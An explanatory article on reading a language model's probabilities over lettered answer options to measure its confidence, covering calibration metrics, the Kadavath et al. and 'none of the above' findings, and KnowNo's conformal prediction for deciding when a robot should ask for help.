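# Using a language model's probabilities over multiple-choice options to measure its uncertainty about what to do

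## Background: token probabilities, answer options and calibration

A language model that plans for a robot has to decide at each step whether the robot should act or ask for help. Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person probably means the plastic one, but the instruction is ambiguous, and a metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses this example to introduce a method for deciding when to ask. The planner is a language model that chooses the next high-level step, which other software then carries out. It writes a short list of possible steps, labels them A, B, C and so on, and picks one. The probabilities it assigns to the letters serve as a measure of its confidence. The robot acts if almost all the probability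 is on one letter and asks for help if the probability is split between two.

### From raw scores to probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a punctuation mark, a single letter. At each position in a text the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually means tens of thousands of numbers or more. A logit can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

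$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. The probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

A program that generates text draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. To measure uncertainty, a program can read the probabilities at the position where the answer letter should come, without drawing a token. The probability of a written-out plan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which tends to shrink as the plan gets longer. An answer letter is normally a single token, so differences in length don't distort the comparison between options.

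Temperature is a positive number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a higher temperature flattens the distribution until, in the limit, every token has the same probability, while a temperature close to 0 concentrates nearly all the probability on the top token. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives exactly the same result as dividing the logits by $T$, so someone who sees only the probabilities can still apply a temperature. Most people use temperature to control how random generated text is, but it can also correct overconfident probabilities.

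The logits depend heavily on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict text. A chat-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions and human preferences. A reasoning model has learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so the first token after the question usually belongs to the reasoning and the answer letter comes much later. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares all three kinds and therefore uses the probability at the final letter.

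### Rescaling over the labels

The softmax spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, and some of it always lands on tokens that are not answer letters. To get a distribution over the options alone, researchers divide each letter's probability by the sum for all the letters on the list:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D + p_E}$$

The result, $q_i$, is the option probability. The table gives invented numbers for the bowl example. The letters' raw probabilities sum to 0.80, and the other 0.20 is on tokens such as a space, an opening bracket or the word "The". The last two columns show the option probabilities with a temperature applied.

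| Option | Raw probability | Option probability | At $T = 0.5$ | At $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.42 | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.380 |
| B: metal bowl in the microwave | 0.28 | 0.350 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| C: plastic bowl in the sink | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.144 |
| D: metal bowl in the sink | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.083 |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.083 |

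A robot that acts only if the top option has a probability of at least 0.6 would ask in the middle column but act at $T = 0.5$, even though the model and the kitchen are the same. A threshold therefore means little until someone has checked it against examples with known answers. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses such examples to set the threshold.

Rescaling also discards how much probability the model gave to the option letters in total. If every raw probability in the table were divided by 20, the five letters together would hold only 0.04, and the other 96% would lie on tokens that don't answer the question. The option probabilities would still be 0.525 for A and 0.350 for B. The model may have been about to write an explanation or ask "Which bowl do you mean?", and the rescaled numbers would not show this. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 audit of model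 reliability, describes the rescaled figure fairly, as a measure of how probability is divided within the answer space after whitespace, punctuation and the openings of reasoning are excluded.

So the sum in the denominator is worth reporting next to the option probabilities, and it can depend heavily on the setup. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) reports an example with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Across 64 questions, the median total probability on the options' first tokens was 0.9334 in the ordinary position and 0.0368 after a prefix that the options shared. Müller and colleagues use the average total on the label tokens as a stand-in for whether a model has understood the task, and for each model they chose the prompt that made this total largest. They excluded the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B because no answer letter was among its 20 most probable tokens.

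That cut-off at 20 is a common practical limit, since many services return only the most probable tokens. Researchers then have to decide how to handle a missing letter. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey answers, gives missing options a capped share of the leftover probability before rescaling, and uses equal probabilities if no letter has a usable value. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, mixes the letters' probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gets more weight when the letters hold less probability. In the thinned-out version of the bowl example, this mixing would leave every option at about 0.2, so the robot would ask. That seems a better default for a robot than plain rescaling, which hides how little probability the letters hold.

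### Calibration and discrimination

An option probability of 0.7 is useful if it tells the robot how often the choice will be right. A model is calibrated when the two agree: of the choices to which it gives 70%, about 70% are right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's choice, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, here the probability of the chosen option. Mattei and Loureiro separate this kind of calibration, which concerns answers to questions, from calibration on the next token of ordinary text. A model could predict very accurately which words people write next and still give bad odds on which bowl they want.

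No finite test can check the definition at every value of $p$, so researchers group the answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

For example, suppose a planner makes 100 choices, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 51 of the 60 are right (85%) and 19 of the 40 are right (47.5%), the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.125. Weighting each gap by its share of the choices gives an ECE of $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.08$, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated planner.

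The ECE ignores the direction of the error. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore also report overconfidence, the average confidence minus the accuracy. For this planner it is $0.78 - 0.70 = 0.08$, which equals the ECE only because the planner is overconfident in both groups. The ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped, so small differences between values from different papers probably mean little. Guo and colleagues use 15 groups of equal width. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten groups with the same number of predictions in each. Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus a separate group for a confidence of exactly 1.

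A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a planner's confidence is useful for deciding when to ask. A second planner gives its chosen option a probability of 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0, better than the first planner's, but any threshold makes the robot either always act or always ask. With the first planner and a threshold of 0.75, the robot acts on 60 choices, gets 85% of them right, and asks about the other 40, where the planner is right less than half the time.

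The second planner lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Every pair is tied for the second planner, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The first planner has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,071 pairs and ties in 858, so the AUROC is $(1{,}071 + 429)/2{,}100$, or about 0.71. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

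The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - c_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Giving 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. The first planner scores 0.184 and the second 0.21, so here the Brier score favours the planner with the worse ECE, and for a robot that has to choose when to ask, that is the sensible verdict. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because honesty minimises it: if an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected score $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$ is lowest at $p = q$.

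These distinctions matter with real models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) scored 15 frontier models this way, using the confidence they stated in words rather than their option probabilities. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than the benchmark's calibrated random baseline. Müller and colleagues warn of a case very close to the second planner, where the ECE can look deceptively good because a model's confidences collapse into a narrow range that happens to match its average accuracy. They therefore plot the whole distribution beside the ECE.

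### Why the probability spreads

Even a perfectly calibrated 0.5 leaves open why the probability is split, and the right response depends on the reason.

The instruction may be ambiguous because the person means the plastic bowl but did not say so. Knowing more about kitchens would make one guess more likely than another, but the person can easily say which bowl they mean, so the robot should ask.

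The model may also be uncertain because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose the person asks for "the bowl that is safe to heat" and the choice is between glass and melamine. The instruction is clear and has a right answer, but the model may never have learned it. Asking the person might help if they know, but looking up the material or reading the mark on the underside of the bowl might help more.

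Several options may also be equally acceptable. If two identical plastic bowls are on the counter, either will do, and asking which one to heat wastes the person's time. The option probabilities could still be 0.5 and 0.5, as they could be in a case of real ambiguity.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures how this last case affects confidence estimates. In one example, a model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol gives the same correct answer in 18 of 20 samples, and the agreement between samples yields a confidence of 0.9. When asked to name an over-the-counter headache drug, it is also right in 18 of 20 samples, but the answers split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen and the estimated confidence falls to 0.3. On a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0%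 on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, while its confidence, measured by agreement, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. This drop in confidence was nearly three times as large as in the 8B version of the model. Wang, Ni and colleagues suspect that the larger model has learned more of the correct answers and alternates among them. Option probability is a different measure from agreement between samples, but it should mislead in much the same way when it is divided among several good options.

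How calibrated the model looks then depends on which answers the person marking them accepts. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the two identical bowls. If the marker picks one bowl at random as the only correct choice, the model is right about half the time and appears perfectly calibrated. If the marker accepts either bowl, the model is right every time at a confidence of 0.5 and appears badly underconfident.

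## The 2022 Anthropic test of lettered answer options

Two tests from before 2022 reached different results on how well option probabilities match accuracy on exam questions. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, an exam of 57 subjects with four options per question, and tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on it. They read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D after the word "Answer:" and compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy there. The gap reached 24 percentage points in some subjects, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.63. With up to five worked examples in the prompt, the largest gap was 14 points and the correlation 0.81. GPT-3 was also very confident in some wrong answers. Asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it gave 97.5% to 23, which is the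 number of pairs. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported better results for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gopher got 60.0% of MMLU right, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, and its predictions looked well calibrated on a plot with one point per subject. Subject averages are a lenient test, because a model can pass even if, within each subject, it is no more confident on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

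The Gopher result led Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic to try a range of multiple-choice formats. Their July 2022 paper provides the main early evidence that option probabilities can be well calibrated.

### Lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They ran only a quick experiment on preference-trained models, in which setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration. Their questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, and from MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logic problems).

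The prompt began with "Question:" and then the question, which in one example was "Who was the first president of the United States?" The heading "Choices:" came next, followed by three options on separate lines, (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers read the probabilities of the labels at that point.

The researchers drew their calibration curves from the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, sorted into ten groups of equal size. They calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) from only the top option of each question, which they note gives a larger error. Both measures matter for a robot, because it acts on the top option but may also use the others to ask "this bowl or that one?" If it gives the second bowl 20%, options with that probability should be correct about 20% of the time.

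The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench as a whole, and also on TruthfulQA and LogiQA, where poor calibration might have been expected. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was usually good without any worked examples and improved with five. These examples came from the same test as the question, and in BIG-Bench from the same subtask, so examples for a kitchen robot should probably be about kitchens.

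*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) tested GPT-3 on questions without listed options and found that adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy but didn't improve calibration. With two examples, GPT-3 was 5.8 points less accurate than with 64, but better calibrated. One possible reason this differs from the Anthropic result is that examples with lettered options teach the model that a bare letter comes next, which matters less when the answer is free text.

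Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. A model that knows nothing about a subject can still be calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over four options and is right a quarter of the time, while a model that is right 90% of the time can be badly calibrated if it always claims 99.9%. Calibration was good overall but fairly bad on some tasks with many questions. A robot's developers therefore can't assume that a planner's probabilities are trustworthy because its success rate is high or because its calibration is good on average over other people's tasks.

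Calibration depended heavily on the format. It was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and has the model write out the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the model sees the options before it chooses. Without them, a model that is sure of the answer might still divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". If it gave 0.5 to the first, 0.3 to the second and 0.1 to some third wording, the most probable answer would have a probability of 0.5 although the model had put 0.9 on the same man. Actions can be worded in even more ways. For example, "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "place the plastic bowl inside the microwave" are the same step. Listing the options settles the wording in advance, and lettering them reduces the choice to a single token.

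### "None of the above"

A model can do well in this format just by comparing the listed options. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether it could tell when every listed answer was wrong. They replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which became the correct answer wherever the original last option had been correct.

When "none of the above" replaced one of the options, accuracy on MMLU fell very significantly, and calibration got much worse for that option. Even the 52B model seemed biased against "none of the above" and chose it too rarely. Worked examples had helped before, but the bias remained with five examples, and 20 were no better. The replacement makes some questions ambiguous or impossible, but Kadavath and colleagues judged it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU.

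Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, examined this more closely in 28 newer models. They first removed unsuitable questions, such as one where replacing the right answer, "a fetus", with "none of the above" makes "an embryo" an arguably reasonable choice. Even when the models reasoned before answering, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% on the standard questions to 65.7% when "none of the above" was correct, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores stayed close to normal when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option. The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model computes the answer first and then finds that it isn't listed, whereas in ethics it has to compare the merits of the options. Choosing a household action is probably closer to the ethics case, because a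 planner usually compares options rather than computing a unique answer.

Tam and colleagues recorded the token probability that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave the option it selected. When "none of the above" was correct, the model chose it less than half the time, yet its average confidence was only about 0.03 lower than on the standard questions. A robot that asks for help when confidence falls below a fixed threshold would therefore hardly have asked more often.

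Llama 3 8B originally chose "none of the above" in 28.5% of the cases where that was the correct answer, and preference training on modified questions raised this to 57.7%. But accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none of the above" was a wrong option. In a robot, the first change would mean fewer wrong actions, and the second would mean more needless questions.

Newer models still have trouble with "none of the above". In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten frontier models to rewrite a question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer the rewritten question. The average score was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, which is compatible with chance. An audit found few malformed outputs, which suggests that bad rewriting explains little of the low scores. In *Your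 Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the right answer was missing and the instructions allowed "none" as a response, but eleven models still gave a false answer in 12% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model.

How often a model chooses "none of the above" depends heavily on how plausible the other options are. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. In one version of a bird-recognition test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none of the above" only 3.2% of the time when it was the only valid answer. On a test with dog pictures and wrong options from unrelated domains, it did so almost every time. A planner that writes its own list of options faces the harder case, because it lists steps it already rates as plausible.

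### P(True): judging one answer at a time

Kadavath and colleagues then showed the model one proposed answer and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False, a format that doesn't need a "none of the above" option. They first tested this with the correct answer and a random wrong answer from each multiple-choice question. The 52B model was well calibrated, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

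The next step was to let the model supply the answer. The procedure, which gives a number called P(True), has two stages:

1. The model answers an open question, and the program samples one answer at a temperature of 1.
2. The program puts this answer into a new prompt as the "Proposed Answer", asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the label for "True".

Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, math word problems and short computer programs. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. But without worked examples the calibration was poor, and typical answers got a P(True) close to 0.5. Examples improved the calibration more than the AUROC. The model could already rank its answers fairly well without them, and they helped turn that ranking into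 usable probabilities.

Models found their own answers harder to judge than answers that people had written for a test. Kadavath and colleagues offer two explanations. A sampled answer may lie close to the model's boundary between valid and invalid answers, since the model would be unlikely to produce it otherwise. Or the model may be overconfident about its own work. The model has no explicit way to know which text it wrote. To check these explanations, they had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. This fits the first explanation, because a weak model's mistakes are often easy to spot.

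Showing the model several of its own samples made it easier for the model to judge whether an answer was correct. In one example, the prompt asks who the third US president was, lists five "brainstormed ideas" (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington), and then asks whether James Monroe is correct. The list gives Jefferson as an alternative and shows that he came up twice. Performance improved significantly on all the tasks with short answers, but less on word problems and programs, perhaps because long answers are harder to compare.

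A model that evaluates its own answers can agree with itself and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that, in medical cases, models that applied concepts more consistently when generating and evaluating answers also reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation in one field, but it is a good reason to check P(True) against outside answers before relying on it.

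Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate their chance of answering correctly before proposing an answer. A 52B model trained this way on trivia had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. When the task was to fill in missing words in stories, its AUROC was 0.606 and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. After training on stories, arithmetic and programs as well, the model had an AUROC of 0.853 and a Brier score of 0.108 on the story task. An estimator trained on trivia would probably also need training on kitchen examples before a robot could use it.

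### A planner that writes its own options

On an exam, someone has made sure that the right answer is on the list. A planner that writes its own options has no such guarantee. The chance that its choice is right is the chance that a right action is on the list, multiplied by the chance of choosing it when it is there:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{listed}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{listed})$$

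Suppose the list contains a right action in 80% of cases, and in those cases the planner's top option is right 90% of the time. A robot that always takes the top option is then right in $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of cases. If the planner's average confidence is 0.9, it is calibrated when the list contains a right answer, as in an exam, but overconfident by 18 percentage points across all the kitchen cases. An option such as "none of these" should receive the probability that no listed action is right, but models tend to give it too little.

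Judging each action separately could help, because the probabilities don't have to sum to 1. The table shows the probabilities an ideal model would give for two listed bowls in three situations, if the question for P(True) is whether that bowl would be an acceptable choice.

| Situation | Option probabilities | P(True) for each bowl |
|---|---|---|
| The person means one of two different bowls, with equal chances | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
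| Two identical plastic bowls, either will do | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Two metal bowls, neither is safe | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

The option probabilities are the same in all three rows, but P(True) differs, and the robot can use it to decide whether to ask, act or look for another bowl. Results from real models will be much less tidy, particularly because models have trouble judging their own proposals. The brainstorming result suggests showing the model the whole list when asking about each action, which takes one extra query per option. The robot would still need labelled examples from its own work to check whether the probabilities are reliable, because Kadavath and colleagues tested questions whose answers a model could have learned from text or worked out. Often a model can't learn or work out in these ways which bowl a particular person wants.

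## KnowNo: how a robot's next action becomes a multiple-choice question

A planner can choose among actions by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences instead of option letters. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), does this for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the apple". For each skill, SayCan computes the probability that a language model would continue the instruction with that description, which is the product of the probabilities of the description's tokens. It multiplies this by the skill's estimated chance of success at that moment, which is low for "pick up the apple" if no apple is in view. The robot carries out the skill with the highest result, SayCan adds that skill's description to the text, and the process repeats until "done"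 scores highest.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct, compared with 67% when it used the language model's probabilities alone. But SayCan never asks for help. It takes the top skill even if another scores almost as high, so only the ranking matters. A robot that has to decide when to ask also needs a measure of how far ahead the top option is, and sentence probabilities measure that poorly.

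One reason is that a description's score is the product of its token probabilities, so longer descriptions tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a description of five tokens scores 0.33 and one of ten tokens scores 0.11. The shorter one scores three times higher, although its tokens are no more probable. A common correction is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 for both, but this can favour long descriptions that contain predictable words. For example, "drawer" is almost certain after "put the coke in the top", so it raises the mean without making the action more likely to be right.

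Paraphrases distort the scores too, because they split the probability of a single answer, as with the different ways of naming George Washington. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", so that rare wordings are penalized less. This usually improved accuracy, but the result is a ratio, which a robot can't treat as the probability that the answer is right. Even with SayCan's fixed list, Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", can distort the scores.

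*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that paraphrases can't change the model's choice if the strings outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. Paraphrases can still change its confidence. Suppose the top option has 0.50, the next 0.20, the rest of the list 0.05, and strings outside the list 0.25. The condition holds, and rescaling the list to sum to 1 gives the top two options 0.67 and 0.27. But if all the outside strings were paraphrases of the second option, counting them toward it would give 0.50 and 0.45. Rescaling would then make the model look fairly sure when it is close to undecided.

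Lettered options remove the direct effect of an option's length and wording on its score. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, point out that letters also save computation, because the model runs once instead of once per option. On a set of science questions, OpenAI's Codex got 83.0% right with letters and 65.6% with the best of three ways of scoring sentences. But the method needs a model that can connect a letter with its option. The original GPT-3 was bad at this, so it did worse with letters, at 41.4% compared with 57.4%. In one example, it chose A when A was pizza, and still chose A when the options were reordered and A was French beans.

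Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of score for a simulated robot arm with three blocks and three bowls. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the position ("next to") or the number ("a few blocks"). The planner, Google's PaLM-2L, wrote a list of options. Conformal prediction then kept those that might be right, called the prediction set, aiming to include the right one in 85% of cases. The robot acted if the set had exactly one option and asked for help otherwise. The table shows the average size of the set and the help rate, which is the share of decisions in which the robot asked for help.

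| Vague part of the instruction | Variance of option length | Letters | Sentence probability | Sentence probability corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.52 | 1.18 options, 18% help | 1.33 options, 32% help | 1.35 options, 36% help |
| Position | 2.81 | 2.23 options, 69% help | 2.50 options, 82% help | 2.67 options, 88% help |
| Number | 8.51 | 2.17 options, 79% help | 4.06 options, 100% help | 4.06 options, 100% help |

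Letters did best in all three settings. Their advantage was largest for vague numbers, where one option may name two objects and another three. In that setting, the robot using sentence scores kept almost the whole list and always asked. Correcting for length didn't help, so length can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate. This is probably partly because the model read all the options before choosing a letter, whereas the prompt for the sentence scores didn't include the list. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that seeing the options first was crucial for calibration. The comparison can't separate this benefit from that of the letters themselves.

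### Putting the Coke in the drawer

Ren and colleagues call their method KnowNo, from "Know When You Don't Know". One of their examples begins with a text description of a robot in an office kitchen. The robot is in front of a counter with a top and a middle drawer, and there are bins for landfill, recycling and compost. A Coke, a bottled unsweetened tea and a Pepsi are on the counter. The request is "Put the Coke in the drawer please."

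The planner first writes four possible next steps. Its prompt contains a few worked examples from other scenes. In one, the request is to put "that drink" in the top drawer while an orange soda and a Pepsi are on the counter, and the four options combine each drink with each drawer. These examples prompt the planner to write options that differ in meaning. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it" would be redundant because they describe the same action. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier handled paraphrases by sampling many answers and then grouping them by meaning. KnowNo avoids the need for many samples by prompting for options with distinct meanings.

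A program then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list to reduce any bias towards particular letters. A new prompt, with no worked examples, repeats the scene and the request, shows the five options and ends with "Which option is correct? Answer with a single letter." The program reads the model's probabilities for the letters A to E as the next token. The table's options are from the published prompt, but its probabilities are invented.

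| Option | Option probability |
|---|---|
| A: pick up the Coke | 0.09 |
| B: pick up the Coke and put it in the top drawer | 0.46 |
| C: pick up the Coke and put it in the bottom drawer | 0.37 |
| D: an option not listed here | 0.05 |
| E: pick up the Pepsi | 0.03 |

The options in a real list can be harder to judge than those in an exam question. Option A is a sensible first move but doesn't finish the job, so whoever labels the example has to decide whether it counts as right. Option C mentions a bottom drawer, but the scene has a top and a middle one. Ren and colleagues also call the middle drawer the bottom one when they list the possible goals, so this is probably loose naming. If option C is read literally, a person who wants the middle drawer would have to choose D.

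Option D is the right answer if none of the actions the planner listed is right. If D is in the prediction set, the person tells the robot what to do. Language models are usually biased against options like D. KnowNo can compensate with a lower threshold, but the robot then asks more questions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the option probabilities into a decision to act or ask. It needs a calibration set, which here is a collection of scenes and requests for which someone has marked the right option. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the version that KnowNo uses. Each example $i$ gets a score,

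$$s_i = 1 - q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the planner gave to the right option. A low score means that the planner favoured the right option, and a score near 1 means that it almost ruled it out.

The developer chooses an error level $\epsilon$, the share of cases in which the prediction set may miss the right option. With $N$ examples sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the rule is to take the score at position

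$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If this score is $\hat{q}$, the prediction set contains every option whose probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

Suppose a developer has 19 labelled examples with these scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.36, 0.43, 0.51, 0.58, **0.66**, 0.74, 0.85, 0.96

At an error level of 0.2, $k = 20 \times 0.8 = 16$. The 16th smallest score is 0.66, so the threshold is $1 - 0.66 = 0.34$. In the Coke example, B and C pass, and the robot asks whether to use the top or the bottom drawer. If B had 0.80 and no other option had more than 0.12, only B would pass and the robot would act. If no option reached 0.34, the robot would also ask, because it acts only when exactly one option passes.

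At an error level of 0.05, the rule takes the 19th score, 0.96, which lowers the threshold to 0.04. Every option except the Pepsi passes. An error level below 0.05 would require a 20th score, which doesn't exist. Without more examples, the only safe choice would be to keep every option every time.

The rule works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all 20 scores are sorted together (leaving ties aside). The right option passes the threshold if the new score is no higher than the 16th smallest of the 19 old ones, which is true for 16 of the 20 positions, or 80%. For $N = 400$ and a target of 85%, $k = \lceil 401 \times 0.85 \rceil = 341$, so the developer uses the 341st smallest score.

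Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the right option. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it is at least $1-\epsilon$ and, with a small adjustment for ties, at most $1-\epsilon+1/(N+1)$. With $N=400$ examples and a target of 85%, coverage is between 85% and about 85.25%.

If the set covers the right option, the robot succeeds at the task, provided that a person answers its questions correctly and it can carry out the chosen action. When the right option is the only one in the set, the robot carries it out. When the set also contains other options, the robot asks the person, who picks the right one. If the right option is missing, the robot either does the wrong thing or asks the person, who stops it, and both count as failures.

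### Reusing one calibration set

The 85% is an average over calibration sets as well as requests. To be sure of averaging 85%, a developer would have to collect 400 new examples before every request. In practice, a developer would label one set and use it for months. If that set happens to contain many easy examples, its scores are too low, the threshold is too high, and coverage stays below 85% for as long as the developer uses the set.

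KnowNo therefore uses a stricter rule. Across random calibration sets, the coverage that a single set provides follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The rule uses a working error level $\hat{\epsilon}$ that is smaller than the true target $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set,

$$\text{coverage} \ge \text{Beta}^{-1}_{N+1-v,\,v}(\delta), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\hat{\epsilon} \rfloor.$$

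The brackets in the second formula mean rounding down. The right-hand side of the first formula is the value that a draw from the Beta distribution falls below with probability $\delta$. The developer looks for the largest $v$ that keeps this value at or above the target.

Ren and colleagues use $N = 400$ and $\delta = 0.01$. For a target of 85%, the ordinary rule has $\hat{\epsilon} = 0.15$ and $v = 60$. The formula then gives only about 0.81, and nearly half of all calibration sets would provide less than 85% coverage. The largest $v$ that meets the target is 44, which gives 0.851; $v = 45$ gives 0.848. The working error level is therefore about 0.11, and the developer takes the 357th smallest score instead of the ordinary rule's 341st. Average coverage rises to 357/401, or 89%. The robot asks more questions as a result, but the developer can be 99% sure that this particular calibration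 set provides at least 85% coverage.

Luck affects coverage far more when the calibration set is small. With the 19 invented examples, coverage averages 80%, but its standard deviation from one calibration set to another is almost 9 percentage points. With 400 examples and the 341st score as the threshold, the standard deviation is 1.8 points.

### Tasks with several steps

Many tasks need more than one decision. If the prediction set contains the right option in 85% of decisions and the misses are independent, it contains the right option at every step of a three-step task only 61% of the time, and at every step of a five-step task 44% of the time. The steps also depend on one another, because each action changes what the planner reads next, so conformal prediction can't treat them as separate examples from the same source.

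Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one example. Someone labels the right option at each step, assuming that the robot has done everything right up to that point. The score of the task comes from the step at which the right option had the lowest probability:

$$s = 1 - \min_t q_t.$$

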